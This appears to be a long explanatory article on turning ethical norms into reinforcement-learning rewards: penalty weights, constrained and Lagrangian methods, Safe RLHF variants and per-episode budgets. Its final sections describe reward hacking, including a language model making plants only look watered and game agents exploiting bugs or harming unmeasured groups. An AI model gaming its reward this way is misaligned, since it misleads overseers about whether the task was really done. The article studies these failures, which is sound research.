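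A small program tracks each norm. For the rule "once you leave home, reach the market before sunset", it records when the agent leaves and counts a violation if the sun sets before the agent arrives. It then resets so it can count repeated violations. The method treats each norm's count as a separate objective, finds the convex hull as before, and calculates the penalties with the smallest sum that make the best policy follow the ranking.

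Neufeld and colleagues prove that any best policy under these penalties has the fewest expected violations of the top norm. Among the policies that achieve this, it has the fewest violations of the second norm, and so on down the list. Task reward only decides between policies that do equally well on every norm. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The designer can put all the norms in order, without ties.
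- The tracking programs receive correct information about what happened.
- Someone can calculate the convex hull, which takes a complete model of the environment even though the agent itself learns without one.
- Training actually finds the best policy.

"Fewest" also refers to a discounted count, in which later violations weigh less. With a discount factor of 0.9, one immediate violation counts as 1, while two violations ten steps from now count as about 0.7 together, so the guaranteed policy would choose the two later ones.

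### A merchant who has to break one rule

In tests of the method, a merchant gathers wood and ore on a small map and sells them at a market. In the first test, the top norm was to reach the market before sunset and the second was to stay out of dangerous areas, but every route to the market crosses a dangerous area. With only the second norm, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both, it crossed only the dangerous area it had to and avoided another that led to more resources.

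The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the deadline had the smaller penalty despite being the more important norm. The paper doesn't explain this, but a likely reason is that the task reward for selling goods already draws the merchant to the market, while the danger penalty has to counteract the task reward. A designer who set penalties by importance alone could easily have chosen the wrong values.

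In the second test, the merchant had to keep moving towards the market, so it couldn't avoid the first dangerous area. Another norm required it to give up its goods if attacked there. The computed penalties were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for refusing to give up the goods. The merchant gave up its goods in the first area and stayed out of the second. Like the 2024 version, the method counts the two violations separately, so the agent still had a reason to behave well after breaking the first norm.

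A third test changed the rules during an episode. Cutting wood was forbidden, with a computed penalty of 88.1, but after 15 steps the merchant was allowed to cut some if it had none. The permission added 88.1 back, which cancelled the penalty. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut wood from the second once the permission applied, and then obeyed the ban again. The agent learns a separate estimate for each norm, so the designer can switch one off without retraining the agent.

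Calculating the penalties for two norms on this small map took about two and a half hours on one processor core in the first test, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of states. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a lot of computation and that their form of learning, which stores a value for every state and action, is unsuitable for complex environments. The method could not be used in this form to set the penalties for a language model.

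### The crash rate a penalty permits

When nobody can calculate the right penalty, it is still possible to check what a chosen penalty implies. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for the nine driving rewards mentioned earlier. They compared three journeys: a car that arrives safely, a car that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. If s is the share of trips that succeed, driving and staying parked are equally good when

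return(parked) = s × return(arrives) + (1 − s) × return(crashes)

One of the rewards, from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections, gives 1 for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that a safe crossing takes 4 seconds and returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1, and a car that waits until the 20-second limit gets −1. Crossing and waiting have the same average return when 9.1/10.9 of crossings, or about 83%, are safe. A car that crashes on one trip in seven therefore gets a higher average return than a car that stays parked. The route is about 20 metres long, so if crashes happen halfway, the break-even point is about one crash every 110 metres.

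A large penalty can be almost as lenient. In another of the rewards, from a 2019 paper on driving through crowds, the collision penalty rises with speed and is about 2,300 at the car's average speed. The break-even point is only about one kilometre per crash, because the routes are short and a parked car loses 120 points before time runs out.

These were the two strictest of the nine rewards, since the other seven rank crashing above staying parked. Knox and colleagues compared them with a rough estimate of the crash rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17 who are over the legal alcohol limit. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drivers would score higher than one that stays parked. The estimates rest on assumed speeds and distances, and one of the nine rewards was written for a racing game, but the gap is too large for these details to matter.

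A designer can use the same equation to choose a penalty. The drunk teenagers' rate is roughly one crash per 2,000 kilometres, or per 100,000 of the short crossings. To make that the break-even point, the designer of the intersection reward would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000. The break-even point also depends on the reward's other terms. If a parked car lost nothing for waiting, the break-even distance at the original penalty of 10 would be about 260 metres per crash instead of 110.

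### Why designers choose lenient penalties

A driving agent that faces a severe crash penalty early in training may learn to stay parked, much as the agents in NormGym learned to wait, and then get no practice. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but object to solving it with a permanently lenient reward. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

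Clipping, a common technique that limits every reward to a fixed range, can also undo a severe penalty. Knox warns about this with the example of a car that gets 1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. If the range is −1 to 1, the collision counts as −1. Driving then scores higher on average than staying parked, which scores 0, as long as more than half of the trips succeed.

Most designers adjust the numbers until the trained agent looks right. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues did this, as did 92% of the 24 reinforcement learning experts in a survey that Knox reports. A penalty chosen this way suits the algorithm and the stage of training that the designer tested. Knox later found in experiments that the reward that works best in one learning set-up can be second-best in another. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024)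 adds that published driving rewards tend to ignore context, so the same penalty applies whatever the driving conditions.

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, so that the designer doesn't need separate weights. Governments already do this for small risks of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars, so a one-in-a-million risk of killing somebody would lower the car's reward for a trip by 11.60 dollars. This makes the trade-offs explicit and ties them to figures that people have debated in public. But the car may then take the risk whenever the trip is worth more than the penalty.

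### A price or a prohibition

For some rules, the designer wants the agent to break the rule when following it would sacrifice too much. A delivery robot should sometimes arrive late if hurrying would waste a lot of energy. Other rules are meant to hold however much the agent could gain by breaking them. The methods of Rodriguez-Soto and Neufeld handle these by setting a penalty larger than any gain in the environment, which works like a prohibition until the gains change. In the garbage game, doubling the reward at the goal to 40 would raise the threshold from 0.7 to 1.3. An agent trained with the old weight of 0.71 would then learn to ignore the bin, although it still wouldn't throw garbage at anyone. Constrained methods don't need a penalty fixed in advance, because they adjust it automatically during training to keep violations within a limit.

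The best-known study of the difference between a price and a prohibition is "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), in which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. For the first four weeks they only counted the parents who collected their children late, which meant a teacher had to stay behind. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about 3 dollars, for parents who were more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Over the following weeks, the number of late parents roughly doubled at the six centres with the fine, and it stayed at that level after they dropped the fine in week 17.

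Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have seen lateness as an imposition on the teacher until the fine made it seem like a service they could buy. Or they may not have known how the centre would react to lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was mild. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

In *Freakonomics* (2005), Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner objected that the fine was too small. A parent who came late every day would have paid about 60 dollars a month, a sixth of the normal fee. A small fine explains why lateness didn't fall, but not why it doubled. Levitt and Dubner also think the fine replaced a moral incentive with an economic one. The study covered only ten centres in one city and tested only one size of fine, so it doesn't show what a fine of 100 shekels would have done.

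The doubling is poor evidence about agents trained on a composite reward. The fine could displace the parents' guilt and sense of obligation, but such an agent loses no reward by breaking a rule unless there is a penalty. If the detector is accurate and the rest of the reward stays the same, raising the penalty can never make the best policy break the rule more often. The objection about size still applies, because an agent will break a rule whenever the penalty is smaller than the gain.

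### Grading one wrong against another

A designer who penalises several kinds of wrong also has to keep the penalties in proportion. One proposal for an "artificial conscience" gives every wrong a "conscience weight", and the AI system chooses the option with the lowest total. Letting someone die has a weight of 1. Killing someone has a weight of

1,000,000 × (1 − h × c) / (1 + 9,999 × h)

where h is how far the person is already in harm's way and c is how far that is their own fault, both from 0 to 1. For people who are endangering others, the proposal sets minimum values of h and c according to how blameworthy they are.

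| Person | h | c | Weight of killing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blameless bystander | 0.001 | 0 | about 91,000 |
| Recklessly negligent driver | 0.99 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Attacker acting on impulse | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| Attacker who planned it | 1 | 0.99999 | 0.001 |

If a reckless driver is about to hit pedestrians, the system would kill the driver to save four of them but not to save one, since 3 is more than 1. It would kill either attacker to save a single victim.

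These results depend on differences in fault too small for any court or model to measure. When h is 1, the formula reduces to 100 × (1 − c), so a person whose fault is 0.98 has a weight of 2 and one whose fault is 0.995 has a weight of 0.5. The formula therefore allows killing the second person to save one life but not killing the first, though their faults differ by only 0.015. The numbers come from one person's intuitions about how many deaths would justify killing each kind of offender.

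Proportionality is harder to get right for smaller harms. Someone who is about to stub another person's toe on purpose shouldn't lose all protection from injury, so the proposal limits the pain a defender may inflict to some multiple of the pain prevented. Possible multiples include 10, 100 and 1,000. The proposal also divides wrongs into two levels, and no number of lower-level wrongs, such as thefts, can outweigh one at the higher level, such as a murder. A weighted sum can reproduce this only if the number of thefts in an episode is limited. If the penalty is 1,000,000 for a murder and 1 for a theft, 1,000,001 thefts are penalised more than one murder.

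The two rules also conflict. The proposal doesn't allow a defender to answer lower-level pain with higher-level pain, whatever the multiple. Suppose the higher level begins at a pain of 100 and the multiple is 10. A defender may then inflict up to 50 to prevent a pain of 5, but must stay below 100 to prevent a pain of 90, which allows barely more pain than the attack would cause. The permitted response therefore becomes smaller relative to the harm as lower-level harm becomes more serious.

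## Limits on violations instead of prices

A designer often knows how many violations are tolerable, but not what penalty would keep an agent below that number. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets the number as a limit, and the penalty is worked out during training.

### The constrained problem

With a constraint, training looks for the policy with

the highest average task return, provided that average violations per episode ≤ d

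where d is the violation budget. Suppose d is 0.5. A policy with a return of 34 and 0.5 violations per episode is then better than one with a return of 33 and no violations, because staying further below the budget earns nothing. It is also better than a policy with a return of 37 and 0.9 violations, because no return can make up for exceeding the budget.

### Finding the penalty during training

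The usual solution is the Lagrangian method, which turns the budget back into a penalty but adjusts that penalty as training proceeds. The adjustable penalty is the multiplier, written λ. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy, using task reward − λ × violations as the reward.
2. Measure the average number of violations, C, and replace λ with λ + η × (C − d), or with 0 if the result is negative.

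The step size η (eta) sets how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the agent is over budget and falls while the agent is under it.

In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating. Suppose the designer tolerates defection in 20% of rounds, η is 0.4, λ starts at 0, and the agent finds its best policy after every update.

| Update | λ | Best policy | Defection rate | New λ |
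|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | defect | 1 | 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.32 | defect | 1 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.64 | defect | 1 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.96 | defect | 1 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.28 | cooperate | 0 | 1.28 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.20 |
| 6 | 1.20 | cooperate | 0 | 1.12 |
| 7 | 1.12 | cooperate | 0 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 1.04 | cooperate | 0 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.96 | defect | 1 | 1.28 |

The multiplier found the threshold of 1 without anyone calculating it. If defecting gained 2 points instead, the multiplier would climb past 2.

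From update 5 onwards, the same five steps repeat. The agent defects in one of the five, an average of exactly 20%, but no single policy defects 20% of the time. If training stops at the step where the agent defects, the designer gets an agent that always defects. A real policy changes more gradually, but *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that methods which alternate in this way don't guarantee that the final policy settles down.

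The update rule causes two other problems. The multiplier starts low, so the agent may commit violations freely early in training, and the budget doesn't limit that harm. Some budgets are also impossible to meet. The "fair" detector in the previous section wrongly flags 10% of cooperative moves, so if the designer allows flags in only 5% of rounds, the multiplier will keep rising even if the agent never defects. Designers usually cap the multiplier.

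### What naming a limit improves

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. A limit of 0.5 violations per episode means the same thing in any environment, whereas the right penalty depends on the other rewards, and each attempt to find it takes a full training run. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable fixed penalty took seven runs, while a constrained method can meet the requirement in one.

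A fixed penalty can also fail to produce the target level of violations. In the table above, every fixed penalty below 1 leads to constant defection and every one above 1 leads to no defection. Ramirez and colleagues give a mathematical example with the same jump. The Lagrangian method reached the exact limit in their example only after they damped its updates.

They also argue that limits improve accountability. Anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and raising the limit is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty relaxes the rule just as much but looks like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit softer preferences, and that a system which meets a limit in training may still exceed it on new data.

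### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model trains on a score learned from people's preferences. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained a separate model to score each. The harm model, called the cost model, gives harmful answers a score above 0 and harmless ones a score below 0.

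They wanted every answer to have a cost of 0 or less. This is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Their multiplier follows a slightly different rule:

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

In the last two of three training rounds, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. If λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit, ln λ rises by 0.04 × 2 = 0.08, so λ becomes about 1.08. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ above zero.

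The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to 53% of the test prompts. After three rounds, this had fallen to 2.5%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because the researchers collected new human judgements in every round and, before the second and third, wrote new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

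Better evidence for the adjustable multiplier comes from a comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. The moderate weights, 1 and 2, still did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 was the judge.

### When harmless answers offset harmful ones

A limit on average cost allows very safe answers to make up for dangerous ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). Two answers with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful. In one experiment, the researchers started with a model whose average cost was below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were harmful. Further training with the average limit didn't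 make it safer.

Their method, RePO, counts only the part of each cost above 0. The two answers then score 0 and 5, which average 2.5. This average can be 0 only if no answer is harmful. The table shows the share of answers that each judge considered safe.

| Model and judge | Before | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, cost model | 44% | 91% | 96% |
| Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | 24% | 51% | 72% |
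| Llama3.2-3B, cost model | 42% | 77% | 91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4 | 22% | 46% | 69% |

The cost model also supplied the training signal, so GPT-4's verdicts are more independent. They also cover a different set of prompts, which may explain part of the gap between the two judges. GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe, even though the method is meant to produce none.

Several later methods are also meant to strengthen the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even its average limit, and requires high confidence that the model does.

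Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the full range of a model's costs before and after safety training. They sort both sets of costs from lowest to highest, compare them rank by rank and require an average improvement of at least 10, counting ranks that get worse as 0. Suppose the original costs are −5, 0 and 5, and the new ones are −45, 0 and 8. The improvements of 40, 0 and 0 average about 13, so the new model passes although its worst answer has become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the worsened ranks to disappear, and say that this typically happens as training converges. They also tested versions that give more weight to the highest costs, which makes it harder for improvements at low ranks to offset worse results at high ones.

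With the small model Qwen2.5-3B, 93% of Safe RLHF's answers were safe according to the cost model, compared with 88% to 97% for seven versions of the new method. The 97% version counted only the highest costs, and its answers were less helpful than Safe RLHF's. Three others reached about 96% with similar helpfulness. On a separate set of harmful requests, scored by an independent judge, two of these three did better than Safe RLHF and the third did about the same.

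Researchers still use the plain average limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the standard form of the problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies a similar trade-off while a model generates text, without retraining it.

### Task return that counts only within the budget

A lexicographic rule ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The ranked norms in the previous section work this way. A designer can add a threshold so that task return counts in full, but only while violations stay within the budget.

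Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, write such a rule as a utility, a formula that scores a whole episode:

utility = gate × return − charge × violations

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−12 × (budget + 0.5 − violations)))

The gate is close to 1 within the budget and close to 0 beyond it. With a budget of one violation, a charge of 1 and a return of 34, the utilities are:

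| Violations | Gate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 34.0 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 32.9 |
| 2 | 0.002 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 0.000 | −3.0 |

An episode with two violations would need a return of about 14,000 to match one with a single violation.

### Average totals or each episode's totals

This rule protects individual episodes only if the designer applies it to each episode before averaging. Suppose two agents each earn 34 in every episode. Agent A commits one violation in each of two episodes, while agent B commits none in the first and two in the second.

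| Agent | Violations | Utility of the average totals | Average of the two utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| B | 0 and 2 | 32.9 | 16.0 |

Applying the utility to the averages hides the difference, because both agents average one violation. Researchers call this approach scalarised expected returns. They use the term expected scalarised returns for averaging the utilities of separate episodes. The two approaches always agree when the utility is a weighted sum. The Lagrangian method shares the weighted sum's weakness, because at any moment it trains on a weighted sum of return and violations.

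Training on each episode's utility requires a reward at every step. Singh and colleagues use the change in utility since the previous step, so the rewards add up to the episode's utility. Suppose the agent has a return of 20 and one violation so far. A second violation that earns 2.5 points changes the utility from 19.0 to −1.9, so the reward for that step is −20.9. The agent has to observe its running totals of return and violations, because the same act is penalised lightly within the budget and very heavily beyond it. Once the agent has exceeded the budget, further task return adds almost nothing to the utility, so it has little reason either to break the rule again or to finish the task.

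### Three dilemmas in Craftax

Singh and colleagues compared this approach with the alternatives in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights creatures. They set up three dilemmas in which breaking a rule could raise the score:

- In No Killing, a violation is killing a harmless creature, such as a cow. These creatures are easy food, but the agent can grow plants instead.
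- In Sustainability, every unit of wood beyond the eighth in an episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, a violation is killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away. Closer kills count as self-defence.

A step with a violation carries a penalty of 10. The researchers trained agents with four methods:

1. The first subtracts the penalty from the reward and has three enforcement modes. "Absolute" ends the episode at the first violation, "calculated" ends it at the fourth, and "heuristic" lets it continue.
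2. The second is a weighted sum, with weights on the penalty from 0.1 to 10.
3. The third is the Lagrangian method, with average budgets of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 violations per episode.
4. The fourth is the per-episode utility. Its strict version tolerates no violations and charges 10 for each one, while other versions allow one, two or four.

The researchers did 183 training runs in all, three for each setting, including several controls and runs without any ethical term. Each run had a billion steps and took about three hours on a high-end graphics processor. The researchers then tested all the agents under the same conditions, counting violations without penalising them or ending the episode.

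### The same averages, different worst episodes

Without an ethical term, agents had an average return of about 37 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of No Killing episodes. Bringing violations close to zero lowered the return by between 5.2 and 6.2 points, or about 16%, for every method. The researchers could not tell the four methods apart by average return and average violations. They expected this, because every point on the best trade-off curve between those two averages can be reached with some weighted sum.

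The agents differed in how their violations were distributed across episodes. The table compares three No Killing agents with similar returns, each tested in about 2,400 episodes.

| Method | Return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
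| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode agent exceeded its budget in only about ten episodes and never killed three creatures. Its average return was about 2.9 points below that of the agents with no ethical term, and the Lagrangian agent's was 2.7 points below. The difference between the per-episode and Lagrangian agents is well within the margin of error.

The gap between the per-episode agent and the weighted sum is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Agents in this game earn more by killing more, so a higher return also means a more lenient trade-off, although Singh and colleagues regard the weighted-sum agent's higher return as an advantage for it in this comparison. A weighted-sum agent with a return of 32.9 averaged only 1.18 kills in its worst tenth of episodes.

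The gap between the per-episode agent and the Lagrangian is small, and the Lagrangian's budget limited its average across episodes, while the per-episode agent was limited to one kill in each episode. Most of the incentive to kill in No Killing seems to come from the first kill. Raising the per-episode budget from one to four didn't increase the return, so an agent with an average limit may have had little reason to kill twice.

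The researchers also checked whether the per-episode agent did better only because it could see its running totals. They gave the same information to agents trained on a weighted sum. At a return of 32.5, these agents averaged 1.12 kills in their worst tenth of episodes, compared with 1.18 for weighted-sum agents without the totals, so the extra information made little difference.

In Sustainability the gap was much larger. At a return of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for the per-episode agent and 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent. But the researchers also report that the per-episode agent committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes. If that were true of all its episodes pooled together, the worst tenth would average at least 2. Both figures can be right only if they are averages over training runs that behaved very differently, and the researchers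 mention that one run collapsed.

### How far the Craftax results reach

Proportional Force revealed little about the methods, because agents without an ethical term almost never killed at a distance. Its rule is also a crude proxy for self-defence. An archer five tiles away can be a serious threat, yet killing one from six tiles counts as an unprovoked attack.

All the results come from one game, with three training runs per setting. The step-by-step rewards add up exactly to the episode's utility only when there is no discounting, but the main experiments used a discount factor of 0.99. Singh and colleagues estimate that discounting can shift the return by as much as 3 or 4 points, which is more than the return lost under the one-violation budget.

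An agent can also behave badly while staying within its budget. The per-episode agent with a budget of one still killed a harmless creature in about half of its episodes (the paper gives both 48% and 56%), which the designer's budget allowed.

### A detector that counts only the first kill

None of these comparisons would have been possible with Craftax's own records. The game awards an achievement the first time an agent kills each type of creature in an episode and doesn't record later kills of that type, so an agent that kills one cow gets the same record as an agent that kills 20.

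If the detector counts at most one violation per episode, a budget of one cow per episode is meaningless because no episode can exceed it. A tester also can't see which agents concentrate their violations in a few very bad episodes, because the spread of a count that is always 0 or 1 depends only on its average.

Singh and colleagues instead counted deaths by comparing the creatures before and after every step. They tested this count on an agent that never attacked, which had to score zero, and on one that always attacked, which had to score many kills. The count can still miss a kill if a new creature takes the dead one's place in the game's memory within the same step. The training penalty was less exact than the count, because two kills in one step drew the same penalty as one.

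### A learned utility that preferred three violations to one

The researchers also tried learning the utility instead of writing it. They collected episodes from agents they had already trained, used their own rule to label which of two episodes was better, and fitted a small neural network to those labels. In No Killing, the strict written rule and the learned one led to nearly the same return, 30.9 and 31.1, with almost no violations.

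In Proportional Force, the learned utility wrongly ranked an episode with three violations above an episode with one. At a return of 40, the network gave the first −21.9 and the second −26.2. No episode in its training data had more than one violation, so the data did not determine the scores for two or three. An agent that had already broken the rule once could then gain by breaking it twice more.

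The agents trained on this utility had an average return of 35.2, compared with 36.7 for those trained on the written rule. Returns varied so much between runs that this difference is weak evidence of harm, but the reversed ranking is a clear fault. A designer who learns a utility from examples needs examples of serious violations, which become scarcer as the agents improve. In this experiment the researchers already had the rule, so learning it added a source of error but no information.

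### When an average limit is the right one

An average limit suits violations that can offset one another. Singh and colleagues give power and bandwidth budgets as examples. If a delivery robot uses too much electricity on Monday and saves the same amount on Tuesday, the total is what the designer wanted. A per-episode limit would make the robot abandon a long delivery needlessly. The Lagrangian method is the simpler choice for such cases.

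Harm to a particular person or animal is different, because sparing one cow doesn't undo the harm to another. If each episode is a conversation with a different user, a limit on average violations also allows the system to treat most users well and a few terribly.

A per-episode limit doesn't restrict the total number of violations across episodes. With a limit of one violation per episode, an agent may commit 1,000 violations in 1,000 episodes, while an average limit of 0.5 per episode allows 500. The designer also has to decide what counts as an episode, because splitting a day's work into ten short episodes allows ten times as many violations. If a harm matters both to each person and in total, the designer can set both a per-episode limit and an average limit.

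## How training exploits a badly specified reward

Penalties and budgets apply only to what the designer's scores measure, so neither can rule out reward hacking. Researchers have worked out when reward hacking is possible in principle, and have measured it in games, simulations and language models.

### When a proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare a proxy reward with the true reward, which captures everything the designer wants. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the average return under the proxy but lower it under the true reward. A change that raises one and leaves the other unchanged doesn't count.

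Suppose a robot has ten meals to deliver on a hospital ward. The true reward is the number of patients fed, while the proxy reward is 10 for a completed round and 0 for anything less.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver all ten meals | 10 | 10 |
| Deliver six meals | 6 | 0 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |

If these are the only policies, the proxy is unhackable, because no change between them raises one measure and lowers the other. But suppose the robot can also toss a coin before each round and deliver either all ten meals or none. This policy averages 5 on both measures. Switching to it from delivering six meals raises the proxy from 0 to 5 and lowers the true reward from 6 to 5, so the proxy is now hackable.

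The same argument works against nearly every proxy. If a proxy is unhackable, some policy must be best under both rewards and some policy worst under both. An agent can mix these two in any proportion. On the true reward, delivering six meals earns the same as completing 60% of rounds and skipping the rest. On the proxy, it earns the same as completing none. Any mixture in between, such as completing 30% of rounds, has a lower true reward and a higher proxy reward than delivering six meals. A proxy avoids this problem if the two percentages are equal for every policy, which means that it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only other exception is a constant reward, which no policy can raise but which gives the agent nothing to learn from.

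This version of the argument assumes an agent that chooses at the start and sticks to its choice. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for agents that choose afresh in every state. Their proof relies on the average return being a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where the weight is how often the agent takes that action in that state, with later occasions discounted. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

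If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, and those policies don't all behave alike, then any true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor identical to it in how it ranks the policies. The policies without any randomness form such a list. If the agent may instead use any policy with close to the best possible return, or any policy that is nearly free of randomness, the only unhackable proxies are still those that are constant or rank policies exactly as the true reward does, because both sets contain a continuous range of mixtures.

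Even with a finite list, small errors in the weights of a composite reward can make it hackable. In one of the paper's examples, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 point is unhackable. But if the third room is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the two less important rooms earns more points than cleaning the important one. Equal weights for ethical criteria carry the same risk whenever one criterion matters more than two others together.

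Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts pairs of policies that training would never come across, so a hackable proxy may cause no trouble in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a more lenient test that starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy is hackable only if maximising it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns. The ward proxy would not count as hackable under this test, since the policy that maximises it feeds everyone. But the test covers only the policy that maximises the proxy, and real training often stops before reaching that policy.

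### Four ways for a composite reward to fail

In the simplest failure, training raises one term of the reward at the expense of the rest. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wanted the plane to survive as long as possible while moving smoothly, but deliberately gave smooth movement too little weight in the proxy reward used for training. Training at first improved both the proxy reward and the true reward, but further training lowered the true reward. The medical rubric whose easy reminders crowded out urgent advice failed in a similar way.

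An agent can also score well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure, as when envious agents destroyed apples to make incomes equal. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on a gridworld in which the agent should water tomatoes but can instead use a bucket to make every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on a hidden score for plants that really had water. The gap shows how far such a reward can overstate success, but it doesn't show that the model was trying to cheat, because the model had no training on this task and its prompt didn't mention the goal.

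Inaction is a particular danger with ethical reward terms, because an agent that does nothing breaks few prohibitions. Pan and colleagues rewarded some Riverraid agents for a "pacifist run", which meant staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some of these agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued. They earned a high pacifist score by staying there, much as the agents in NormGym avoided penalties by waiting.

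Finally, training can shift harm to something that no term in the reward measures. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Pan and colleagues trained agents to give insulin, with a reward based only on the patient's health risk. Larger neural networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Their treatment cost more overall, even after counting the emergency visits it prevented, at 1,350 dollars per visit and 0.32 dollars per unit of insulin. Some patients would pay for the lower risk, but others couldn't afford to, and the reward didn't account for them.

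How a designer can repair a reward depends on the mechanism. Changing the weights can fix the smooth-flying problem, but no choice of weights makes a health score reflect the price of insulin.

The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts failures by what the model exploits: surface features of an answer, shortcuts in reasoning, weaknesses of the judge, or the environment itself, including test files and logs. They attribute these failures to a reward that compresses many qualities into one number, so good and bad behaviour can get the same score. Training then favours the easiest way to earn a high score, while models and judges adapt to each other. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking the inevitable result of this process, but the experimental record doesn't support a claim that strong, because some faulty proxies have done no measurable harm.

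### More capable agents, worse results

The best-known early evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four environments (road traffic, a COVID-19 policy simulator, Riverraid and the diabetes simulation). They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. In five of the nine cases, larger networks ended up with a lower true reward, and in four of those five the fall was sudden.

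One of the sudden falls occurred where cars from a slip road merge onto a highway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Beyond a certain size, the networks stopped the merging cars. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway kept moving fast, while only a few were stuck on the slip road. A reward based on an average can therefore improve while a small group suffers all the harm.

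The type of fault seems to matter. True reward fell as networks grew for only one of the four proxies that measured the right things with the wrong weights, but for four of the five that measured the wrong thing, left something out or covered too small an area. Nine cases are too few for a firm rule, and Pan and colleagues designed the faults themselves. Still, the pattern suggests that designers should check what a reward's terms measure before fine-tuning their weights.

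Checking for a positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward would have missed most of these problems, because in most cases the two were positively correlated across episodes even after training had gone wrong.

### Reward against conduct in MACHIAVELLI

In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games with labels for harmful choices such as killing, stealing and deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) summarises the original finding that agents trained without ethical guardrails were the best at achieving their goals but also behaved the worst.

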